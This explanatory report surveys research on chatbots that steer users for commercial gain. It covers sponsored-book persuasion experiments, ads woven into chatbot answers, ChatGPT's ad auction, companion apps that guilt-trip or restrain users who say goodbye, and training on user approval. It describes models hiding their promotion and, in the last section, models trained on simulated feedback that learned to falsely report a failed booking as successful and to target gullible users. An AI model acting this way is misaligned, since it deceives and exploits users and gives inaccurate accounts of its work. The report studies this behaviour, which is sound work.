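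A detector trained on disguised pushes scored 95.5%, so they contain patterns that a program can learn. But whoever runs the detector has to know roughly what kind of disguise to expect. Training on a mixture of styles that included this disguise raised the score for commercial models to 84.3%, but chatbot operators can keep inventing new disguises.

The first question was easier. Detectors scored around 89% at recognising replies that exploited a disclosure, whether or not the model was hiding its goal. An outside auditor might therefore be able to show that an assistant had used Dana's debts to pressure her, but not that the operator had told it to promote the loan.

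Even so, a detector with a score of 89% would not give reliable warnings on someone's phone. In a test where 9% of replies were exploitative, one of the better detectors caught about two thirds of those replies, and about a third of its alarms were false. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and the detector made mistakes at the same rates, about five in six alarms would be false. The detectors also missed more exploitative replies to people who disclosed a vulnerability than to people who said the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because comforting someone about money worries uses many of the same words as exploiting those worries.

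Other researchers have tried showing users the tactics that a chatbot is using, which demands more effort from users but does not require knowing the operator's intentions. Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler solution, in which platforms that host other companies' assistants require operators to register their commercial goals. An auditor could then look up a goal instead of inferring it from the wording of a reply.

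## Paid promotion inside chatbot conversations

An operator's most obvious commercial goal would be to sell something, and many companies would pay to reach people while they are asking a chatbot for advice. In experiments, chatbots instructed to promote particular products changed what a large share of people chose. OpenAI and Meta say they instead show ads outside the chatbot's answers, though they use conversations to decide which ads to show. There is much less evidence on how such ads affect people.

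### An experiment with sponsored books

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro at Princeton University recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books for the two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They registered their predictions and methods beforehand, which makes it harder to report only convenient results. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real books and picked one to receive afterwards. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

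Participants shopped in one of five ways:

- Search: an ordinary results page put the sponsored books at the top, without a label.
- Chat with placement: a chatbot recommended five books at a time in a row that people could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, but the chatbot described every book neutrally.
- Chat with persuasion: the layout was the same, but the model had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
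- Persuasion with a warning: participants also knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Concealed persuasion: the model had instructions to persuade people subtly and to hide that it was doing so.

| Way of shopping | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
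| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasion with a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

About 61 of every 100 people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with 22 of every 100 who used the search page. The chat format and the position of the books account for about four of the 39 extra people, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade accounts for the other 34 or so.

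The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b), with no significant differences between them. Newer models may be less willing to promote products. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the operator's option in the test with customers who were anxious and short of money, although promoting a novel is a much more innocent request.

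The models rarely lied about the books. They used 67 more words on average to describe the sponsored books and praised them in almost every conversation. They often described the other books flatly or added a caveat. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had disparaged or neglected the alternatives. The only kind of praise clearly linked to their choices was personalisation, in which the chatbot explained how a book matched tastes the reader had mentioned. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics and may have adjusted them to readers who were already interested.

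### What the warning and the detection score show

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of one, so a modest benefit is quite possible. The researchers tested the versions with and without a warning in separate experiments about two weeks apart, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. Even with the warning, the share clearly stayed well above the 27% who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot described every book neutrally.

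A likely reason is that a label marks the sponsored book but not the rest of the sales pitch, such as the chatbot's lukewarm description of the book next to it. In some conversations, the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

When the chatbot hid its promotion, it was less persuasive and the promotion was harder to detect. The chatbot still led about 14 more people in 100 to choose a sponsored book than neutral descriptions did.

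The detection score reflects both whether participants noticed steering and how accurately they identified the sponsored books, so it differs from the share who noticed. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who had were asked which books the system had favoured, and their score was the proportion of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. With open persuasion, 22.3% noticed something and their answers were right 80.1% of the time, which gives the average score of 17.9%. With concealed persuasion, only 14.6% noticed anything. The low scores therefore come mainly from people who did not suspect steering, since those who did could usually name the right books.

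The 35.1% for the group with labels seems surprisingly low, since the answer was on the screen. Some of these people may have seen the labels but not thought of a labeled promotion as bias, so the score does not show that two thirds of them missed the labels.

### How much harm the steering did

Participants could also give up their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people who had been persuaded valued their choices as much as anyone else did. That seems generous, since in every group most people preferred a dollar to a book they had just picked. (The researchers eventually paid people the price of the book instead of supplying it, but neither side knew this during the experiment.)

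The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book now gave it up. People who had seen the labels changed their minds just as often, so they seem to have learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

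The experiment is strong evidence that the influence works, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone ends up worse off. The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, and a reader who picks a disappointing novel loses an evening or two.

The participants also weren't confiding in the chatbot. They had revealed nothing more intimate than their reading tastes, and the task took them about 11 minutes. Someone like Dana might be more careful about a loan than about a free book. But the participants could see several books side by side, while Dana might hear about only one lender. A real sponsor would also try to reach the people most likely to want its product, while the experiment assigned sponsorship at random.

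### Ads woven into answers about something else

The Princeton participants knew they were shopping. People may find promotion harder to recognise when a chatbot is helping them with something else, which is what Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, investigated at the University of Michigan. (The published version of 2025 has the title *Ads that Talk Back*.)

Researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. Its software identified the topic of each conversation and inferred the user's background, interests and personality from what they typed. It then picked one of ten products related to the topic, and the model worked the product into the answer. The 179 participants believed that the study was about the chatbot's personality. They used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then chatted freely for a few minutes. About a third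 saw no ads, a third saw unlabeled ads, and a third saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained one.

Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only three or four people clicked it (both numbers appear in the paper). Several people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them, which suggests a chatbot should be able to answer questions about its ads truthfully.

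Participants who used the GPT-4o version with unlabelled ads rated it as more helpful and credible than the version without ads. Labelling the ads made people trust the chatbot less. When asked directly about ads in answers, participants tended to call them manipulative and intrusive. An operator that cared only about its ratings would have a reason to leave the label off or make it easy to miss.

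In a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) write that many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions. This influence is self-reported, as the experiment did not measure purchases. Each combination of model and ad type had about 30 participants, so the differences in ratings are rather uncertain.

The ads were also unusually frequent, appearing about eight times per conversation. Rarer ads might annoy people less and be even harder to spot. Everyone who saw ads had a chatbot that used their profile, so the experiment cannot show whether using the profile made any difference.

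### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. Adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, see the ads. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so even a small effect could reach many people.

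According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users from October, the process works roughly as follows:

1. Someone sends a message, and the ad system assesses what the conversation is about and what the person is trying to do. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model does this across several turns of the conversation.
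2. The system looks for suitable ads. It considers the wording of each ad, the page it links to, the advertiser's choice of audience and any "context hints", in which the advertiser describes the conversations it wants to appear beside.
3. If the user has personalised ads switched on, the system can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads.
4. It ranks the candidates by relevance and by how much each advertiser has bid, among other things.
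5. The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. The advertiser pays for views or clicks and receives totals, not conversations.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a review of company documents, describes OpenAI's ad ranking as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a lender bids $4 a click and scores 0.5, while a budgeting app bids $3 and scores 0.9, the app wins by 2.7 to 2.0. It then pays only enough to match the lender's 2.0, which is 2.0 divided by 0.9, or about $2.22 a click. OpenAI's formula may differ, but any system like this makes what a user reveals commercially valuable, because an ad that matches it more closely can win with a lower bid.

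People can turn off the use of past chats and memories for ads, which then depend mainly on the current conversation. OpenAI does not yet offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, described a version in August that asked users to opt in before any personalisation began. The October help page instead describes an opt-out, so the default may depend on where someone lives.

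### Which confidences are off limits

OpenAI says it does not place ads near sensitive subjects, including personal health, mental health and politics. It also shows no ads in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update memory, or in accounts it believes belong to people under 18. If these rules work as described, they keep ads away from much of what people confide.

Debts, divorce and loneliness are less clear. The help page does not name them, but the word "including" implies that its list is incomplete. Dana's message about her credit cards and her partner could count as a question about money or as a sign of distress. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) reported in August that advertisers in some sensitive fields had become eligible, and counted four changes to the advertising rules since March. A lender that met OpenAI's criteria might therefore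 be able to advertise beside a question about budgeting.

The rules also concern where an ad appears. The help page does not rule out that a past conversation about an excluded subject could influence an ad beside a conversation about a harmless one. For example, it is unclear whether months of messages about anxiety could affect which ad someone sees when they ask for holiday ideas. Users can switch off the use of past chats and memories, or avoid ads altogether by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer messages on the free one.

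OpenAI says advertisers never receive users' conversations, memories or names. But a click can still hint at what a user was discussing, because advertisers may add tracking codes to their links, according to the advertisers' version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. A lender could run one ad with a hint about credit card debt and another with a hint about home improvements, and give each its own code. It could then guess what a visitor had been discussing, and it would learn the visitor's name if they applied for a loan. The guess could be wrong, because hints only guide how ads are matched to conversations. It would also reveal much less than the conversation titles that trackers collected from some other chatbot sites.

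Advertisers can also upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI compares with its users' accounts. Joseph Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, found this option when he bought two ads to see how the system worked. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) reports that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can aim ads at the people on it. That minimum should stop someone from singling out an ex-partner, but a large lender could still reach its past customers while they were asking ChatGPT about money.

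### Whether ads can change the answers

OpenAI says that advertisers cannot shape or rank ChatGPT's answers, and that ads run on separate systems from the model that generates them. By default, ChatGPT does not have access to the ad below its answer, but a user can choose to share the ad with it and ask questions about it.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses an independent audit of who sees the ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. They confirmed that the ads were clearly separate from the answers on the screen, and found that most promoted ordinary consumer brands.

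The audit also found that accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. For every extra $10,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were about 18% lower. The researchers could not tell why. The pattern could arise if advertisers of cheaper goods bid more often, so it does not show that OpenAI targets people with less money. But people with less money are presumably also less likely to pay for a plan without ads, so they would still see more of them.

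Showing an ad separately from the answer does not prove that advertisers had no influence on the answer. To check this, outside researchers would have to compare many answers to the same questions with and without advertisers competing for them. The company's account is plausible, though. If it is right, ChatGPT's ads differ in the most important respect from what the experiments tested, because in both experiments the model that gave the advice also promoted the product.

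The chatbot in the Princeton study that comes closest to ChatGPT's current ads listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. About 27% of people using it chose a sponsored book, compared with 20% expected by chance. But even that chatbot included sponsored books among its own recommendations without labelling them, which ChatGPT does not do with its ads. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ChatGPT's current ads, but a better one to what could happen if a company gave the model itself a sales goal.

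Even a clearly labelled ad could exploit a weakness through its timing, for instance if Dana saw a loan offer just after describing her debts. How many people see such ads depends largely on how well OpenAI's topic rules work, and the published evidence on that is inconclusive.

### Conversations that shape ads elsewhere

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that Meta announced it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI tools to target ads outside those conversations, on its social media platforms. The plan excluded users in the UK, the EU and South Korea. Meta also said it would not use conversations about sensitive topics such as health, political views and sexual orientation, but it remains unclear how it will recognise these topics.

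Using chatbot conversations to target ads in other apps keeps ads out of the chatbot's answers, but it makes the link between confiding and advertising harder to see. A ChatGPT user who sees an ad for a budgeting app below a question about budgeting can guess why it appeared. Someone who tells Meta AI about a break-up and later sees an ad for a dating service on Instagram might attribute it to their age or to something they had looked at. A label would show that the company had paid for the ad, but not whether the conversation was used to target it.

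### The dispute over incentives

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it pays for free access. Running ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, and without ads the free version would presumably be slower, more limited or less capable. Some people who confide in chatbots could not afford a subscription, let alone a therapist. OpenAI also argues that ads can be useful to people who are already comparing products. A March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that few people dismissed the ads and that OpenAI's measures of consumer trust had not changed.

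That last result is encouraging but hard to assess, because the update doesn't include the measures or the numbers. It also covers less than two months. One would expect trust to remain stable if the ads were harmless, but the Michigan participants also kept trusting a chatbot whose ads they had not recognised.

Critics are more concerned about how advertising revenue will change chatbots over time. *Advertising Will Change AI* (dfewer, 2026), a blog post on the website of the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers become a second customer, "the one with the real money", which gives the developer a reason to shape users to suit advertisers instead of adapting the product to users. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* concedes that the current ads are familiar and rather banal, but predicts that OpenAI will move on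 to more sophisticated ones because the best ad for a seller is one that nobody recognises as an ad.

When Privacy International published *From chatbots to adbots* in November 2024, OpenAI was saying that it had no current interest in putting ads in ChatGPT. The campaign group advised readers to be sceptical, because search engines and social networks had also started without ads. ChatGPT had ads fifteen months later. The rules on advertisers have also changed repeatedly, so today's restrictions are not fixed.

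But the critics' argument is a forecast, and it might be wrong for commercial reasons. A company whose chatbot secretly favoured sponsors would risk losing the trust that makes its advice valuable to them. Some of the Princeton readers gave up their books once they learned what the chatbot had been doing. Users can also switch to a competitor, and Anthropic says that Claude will remain free of ads and unsolicited product placements. But these pressures work only if people find out about the promotion, and most participants in both experiments did not notice it by themselves.

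As of May, the review of company documents had found no publicly documented product that auctioned space inside the text of an answer. Researchers are already working on the idea, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) is a benchmark of which ads people prefer to see in a model's responses. The critics are probably right about the direction of the incentives, but it is much harder to predict how far companies will go.

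Paid content could also get into a chatbot's answers without the chatbot's company selling it. Many AI systems now use outside tools, for instance to search a shop's catalogue, and read what the tool returns before they reply. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined 6,499 ads that 226 such tools had returned. Only 9.3% carried a sponsored label, and 42.2% disclosed none of the five things the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the commercial relationship. For nearly half of the tools, the topic of the request made no difference to the ads, so much of this advertising is still crude. The study did not measure what the AI systems then told their users. But a model that receives an unlabelled ad has little basis for warning users about it, and might pass it on as ordinary advice.

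## Companion apps that pressure users not to leave

Companion apps can profit from influencing users without promoting a product, because subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising all bring in more money when people keep using the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that five popular companion apps often responded to a goodbye by making users feel guilty, stirring their curiosity or pressuring them to stay. In the paper's experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation about 30 to 90 seconds longer. The study is good evidence that these tactics exist and have an immediate effect, but it provides little evidence on whether they harm users.

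### Why the goodbye is a useful moment to study

It is usually hard to tell whether a chatbot is keeping someone talking against their wishes, because a long conversation may simply be a good one. A goodbye removes much of that doubt because, as De Freitas explained to Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, it clearly shows that the user wants to leave. If the chatbot's reply makes leaving harder, anyone reading the conversation can see that it conflicts with what the user wants.

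The researchers searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app, and with a companion from an earlier experiment. More than half of the longest conversations included one. This is probably partly because the search covered every message, so longer conversations had more chances to include a word like "bye". Still, the people most involved in a conversation seem to be the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives an app an opportunity to respond.

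### What six apps replied

The paper's abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but the language model GPT-4o played the user in all of them. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times on each of six apps, starting afresh each time so that the app had no history with the user. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the replies and found six tactics.

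| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Hurt feelings | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | Grabbing the user's arm and saying "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

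The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The headline rate of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The paper's closing discussion gives the rate as "nearly half", which doesn't match the paper's own counts.

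The replies counted in the 37% also vary widely in severity. A friend might ask "Are you going somewhere?" without manipulating anyone. Claims of hurt feelings made up about 8% of the five apps' replies, and attempts to restrain the user about 5%. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and some users may want a possessive character. But role-play cannot explain all of these replies, because Replika offers a single companion, markets it as one "who cares", and still used these tactics more often than Character.AI.

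None of the tactics depended on anything the user had confided. The apps had received only four short messages, and the same tactics would work on anybody.

The researchers collected the replies before late May 2025, when they reused some in an experiment, so the apps may behave differently now.

### What happened when people tried to leave

To test whether the tactics worked, De Freitas and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 3,458 American adults. (The abstract gives four experiments and 3,300 people.) In the first, 1,161 people each talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, then sent one of three goodbyes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics in reply. A prominent button for ending the conversation appeared, but participants could stay for up to ten more minutes. They did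 not know that they would receive a small bonus for the extra time.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Words written | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 2 | 46 |
| Missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 14 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 11 | 48 |
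| Hurt feelings | 42 | 0.93 | 10 | 70 |

All figures are averages. The last column comes from a later experiment with different people.

Every tactic clearly increased all three measures of engagement. The widely quoted "up to 14×" figure refers to the number of messages people sent after Jessie told them, "before you go, I want to say one more thing." They sent 3.4 more messages than people who got a neutral farewell, which is more than 14 times the neutral group's average of 0.23. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone replies to a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added 82 seconds and about 15 words.

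Participants in the experiment said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so their goodbyes did not show that they wanted to leave. Many evidently did, though, because when the researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the tactics, they found that in about three quarters the person repeated that they were going.

The second experiment tested whether the "missing out" line needs a long conversation to work. It had about the same effect on people who had talked to Jessie for five minutes as on those who had talked for fifteen. In the Harvard Gazette article *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas said that nobody should feel immune, since the tactics worked on a general population after five minutes. His warning is fair for brief encounters, but comparing five minutes with fifteen is a poor guide to what happens after months with the same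 companion.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Expected enjoyment did not seem to be why people stayed. In the second experiment, people who received the "missing out" line and people who received a neutral farewell both rated how much they would enjoy continuing at about 57 out of 100. The "missing out" group was much more curious, however, averaging 68 compared with about 51.

In the first experiment, a statistical analysis also linked anger to more messages and more words for all five tactics, but not to more time, which fits people sending a quick retort and leaving. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers did not randomly assign people's feelings and asked about them only after the conversation ended.

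Many people were just being polite. About 43% of the replies the researchers read were courteous, including more than half of the replies to the "hurt feelings" line. Even after Jessie claimed to grab someone by the arm, one person offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". In the 1990s, Nass found the same habit in people using desktop computers.

A plea to stay, like a guilt trip, is open about its aim, so it counts as manipulation only under the broader definition. It meets that definition because it exploits people's reluctance to be rude.

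### Why some tactics cost companies more than others

In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app from an invented company and read one exchange in which the user said goodbye. They reacted worst to the company when the app's reply used restraint or expressed hurt feelings. Intention to quit was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after restraint and 70 after hurt feelings. Intention to criticise the app to others was 35, 67 and 62, respectively. People also thought more strongly that the company deserved a lawsuit, although those ratings stayed below 40.

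The "missing out" line had no detectable downside on any of these measures, even though it had kept people talking the longest. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes customers will punish manipulative apps. A company that tested different replies and tracked how many users left could end up dropping the crude tactics and keeping the most effective one.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His data are slightly more encouraging, since readers rated all five tactics, including this one, as more manipulative than a neutral reply. They apparently noticed something but did not mind enough to want to quit. Noticing may also offer some protection. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the research, reports that curiosity did less to keep people talking when they perceived an intent to manipulate.

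These reactions were all to one line from an imaginary product. Someone who has spent a year with a companion, and would lose it by quitting, might put up with much more pressure.

### Deliberate design or a side effect of training

The audit cannot show whether anyone at these companies intended their companions to pressure users not to leave. A developer might have written such an instruction, or training might have favoured replies that kept conversations going. A model could also have picked up clingy farewells from fiction and chat logs in its training data. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Training that rewards users' approval has produced other behaviour that developers said they did not intend.

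Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. It focuses on mental health, sold no premium extras at the time and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. The researchers had predicted that it would not use the tactics, and they take the result as support for their view that a company's aims shape its app. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and it may run on a different model with different instructions. Financial incentives alone also don't explain why Chai used the tactics less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz, since both apps showed ads and sold extras.

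In at least one case the wording was probably deliberate. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, a companion app called Cute AI shows users a plea not to leave and two choices, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The choices are interface text, which a person normally has to write, rather than lines generated by a model in conversation.

The origin of a tactic makes little difference to its effect on users, but it matters more for deciding who is responsible and how to stop it. A company can quickly delete an instruction, but a tendency that comes from training may remain after attempts to remove it.

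### Manipulative design beyond the goodbye

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for a feature that tricks or pressures people into acting against their own interests, such as a subscription that is easy to start but hard to cancel. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) reviewed earlier lists of dark patterns for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Their paper, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, identifies 37 that could apply to chatbots. It covers general chatbots, which most people who confide in AI use but which De Freitas and colleagues left out of their audit.

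In one of their examples, they told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret, and it replied that the secret was safe. When they asked whether it promised not to tell, it answered, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." Meta keeps such conversations, and contractors may read them. The reciprocal chatbots in the London trial gave similar assurances because researchers had instructed them to, whereas Meta AI is a product that anyone can use.

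Other examples are less convincing. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for help understanding lab results, it offered to interpret the report if they shared the details, leaving out their name and ID number. They classify this as "Safety Blackmail", a pattern in which a service uses someone's distress to extract unnecessary data. But a chatbot can't interpret a report it hasn't seen, and advising people to remove their names is good practice. The list is a useful guide to what to look for, but it does not measure how common the patterns are or how much they affect people, and the researchers describe the effects as hypothetical.

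They also argue that dark patterns can work on people who know they are talking to a chatbot, because the patterns exploit social habits instead of a false belief. They did not test this, but the experiments with Jessie support it. Participants knew from the start that Jessie was an AI companion, and many still answered its pleas politely. Reminding them that it was a machine would have told them nothing new. Luria made the same point to Karpas, adding that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot.

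Knowing that you are talking to a machine is different from recognising its manipulative tactics. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined how 34 participants perceived such tactics. Each participant read eleven scenarios and compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one. They readily objected to sexual role-play, false claims of authority, intrusive questions and signs of a commercial motive. But they often accepted flattery, politeness and long-windedness as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement.

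A minority of participants accepted or even preferred some replies they recognized as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. People probably notice manipulation even less in real life, where they have no neutral version of a reply to compare it with.

### People who are attached to a companion

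Hardly any of this evidence comes from the people who matter most here, those who already feel close to a companion. There may be many such people. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) is a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into continuing conversations, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some begged for love or started unwanted sexual interactions. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

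With only sixteen people, the study is too small to show how often this happens, and users' diaries cannot establish that companies designed it. But the study suggests that the pressure can go well beyond a clingy farewell. It also raises the possibility that the experiments underestimate guilt. Guilt usually depends on an existing bond, as De Freitas and colleagues point out, so an unfamiliar chatbot called Jessie was unlikely to provoke much of it, while a companion that someone has talked to every night for a year might. Long-standing users, however, may have seen the same plea so often that they ignore it.

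### Whether extra minutes amount to harm

Staying 82 seconds longer harms almost nobody. One such reply a day would add about eight hours a year if the effect lasted, but people would probably get used to the replies. Some of the extra time might do them good, since De Freitas's earlier research found that companion apps can reduce loneliness.

People can reasonably object to the tactics even if the time spent is harmless, because they should be able to end a conversation without managing a program's supposed feelings. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend that chatbots, by default, not respond to a goodbye with simulated distress or guilt. Flourish already avoids this, so the recommendation does not seem technically difficult to follow.

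More serious harm would have to come from what happens during the extra time or from how the tactics leave people feeling. Suppose Dana tells a companion at midnight that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely without her. She might answer kindly and close the app, or she might start talking about the break-up again and still be awake at two. The experiments could not detect the second outcome because they ended every conversation within ten minutes of the goodbye. They also did not measure whether people who stayed revealed more about themselves, spent money or felt worse the next day.

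## GPT-4o, training on user approval, and the lawsuits that followed

The audit of companion apps did not establish whether their clingy goodbyes came from instructions or from training. Training alone can produce harmful influence, because it can reward replies that users like over replies that are good for them. Researchers have shown this clearly with simulated users, and a milder version occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege much worse, including that ChatGPT contributed to several deaths, but no court appears to have decided whether it did.

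### How ratings reward whatever earns approval

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

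Suppose Dana writes at midnight that she is about to send her former partner a furious message. Her rating could affect the model as follows:

1. The model could suggest that she wait until morning, or it could tell her that her anger is justified and she deserves to be heard. It gives the second reply.
2. Dana feels better and clicks the thumbs-up button.
3. The developer combines her rating with many others and trains the model to produce well-rated replies more often.
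4. The new version is slightly more inclined to endorse whatever upset people propose. If this earns it better ratings, the next round of training strengthens the habit.

Dana gives her rating within seconds. She may regret the message by the next afternoon, but she is unlikely to change the rating. The developer may have wanted only to make the chatbot more helpful.

Reassurance probably matters more to someone who confides fear or shame than to someone who wants a recipe, so it may have more effect on how they rate the response. What people confide also helps the model tell them apart, which allows it to learn different behaviour for different people.

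Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose 2% of users approve 80% of the time when a model encourages them to do something harmful, and 40% of the time when it advises caution. For the other 98%, those rates are 30% and 70%. A model that encourages everyone gets approval in 31% of conversations, and one that is cautious with everyone gets it in 69.4%. A model that encourages only the 2% gets it in 70.2%. The advantage is less than one percentage point, but training favours whatever scores highest, and the model can get that extra approval only if something in the conversation reveals who the 2% are.

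### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training finds such strategies. They started with a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their situations. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

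| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a harmful temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in to it | To encourage it and leave out the drawbacks |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To play down the risks so that the user would try it |
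| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

In those runs, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in these conversations into two groups, with background notes implying that one group was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the other was independent. Only the first group rewarded encouragement to do something harmful.

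Even when users described as gullible made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite replies to two users whose situations were almost identical but whose characters were described differently. The model also learned to target users when the notes did not call anyone gullible, so it could learn from other cues.

The experiment cannot show how common this is in real products, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each kind of reply and so built in the reward for doing harm. They found that a fairly simple training method reliably leads a model to exploit that reward, despite earlier safety training, and can confine the harm to a small minority of users. It is unknown whether 2% of real users would reward such replies, but it seems plausible, since people often like being told they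 are right.

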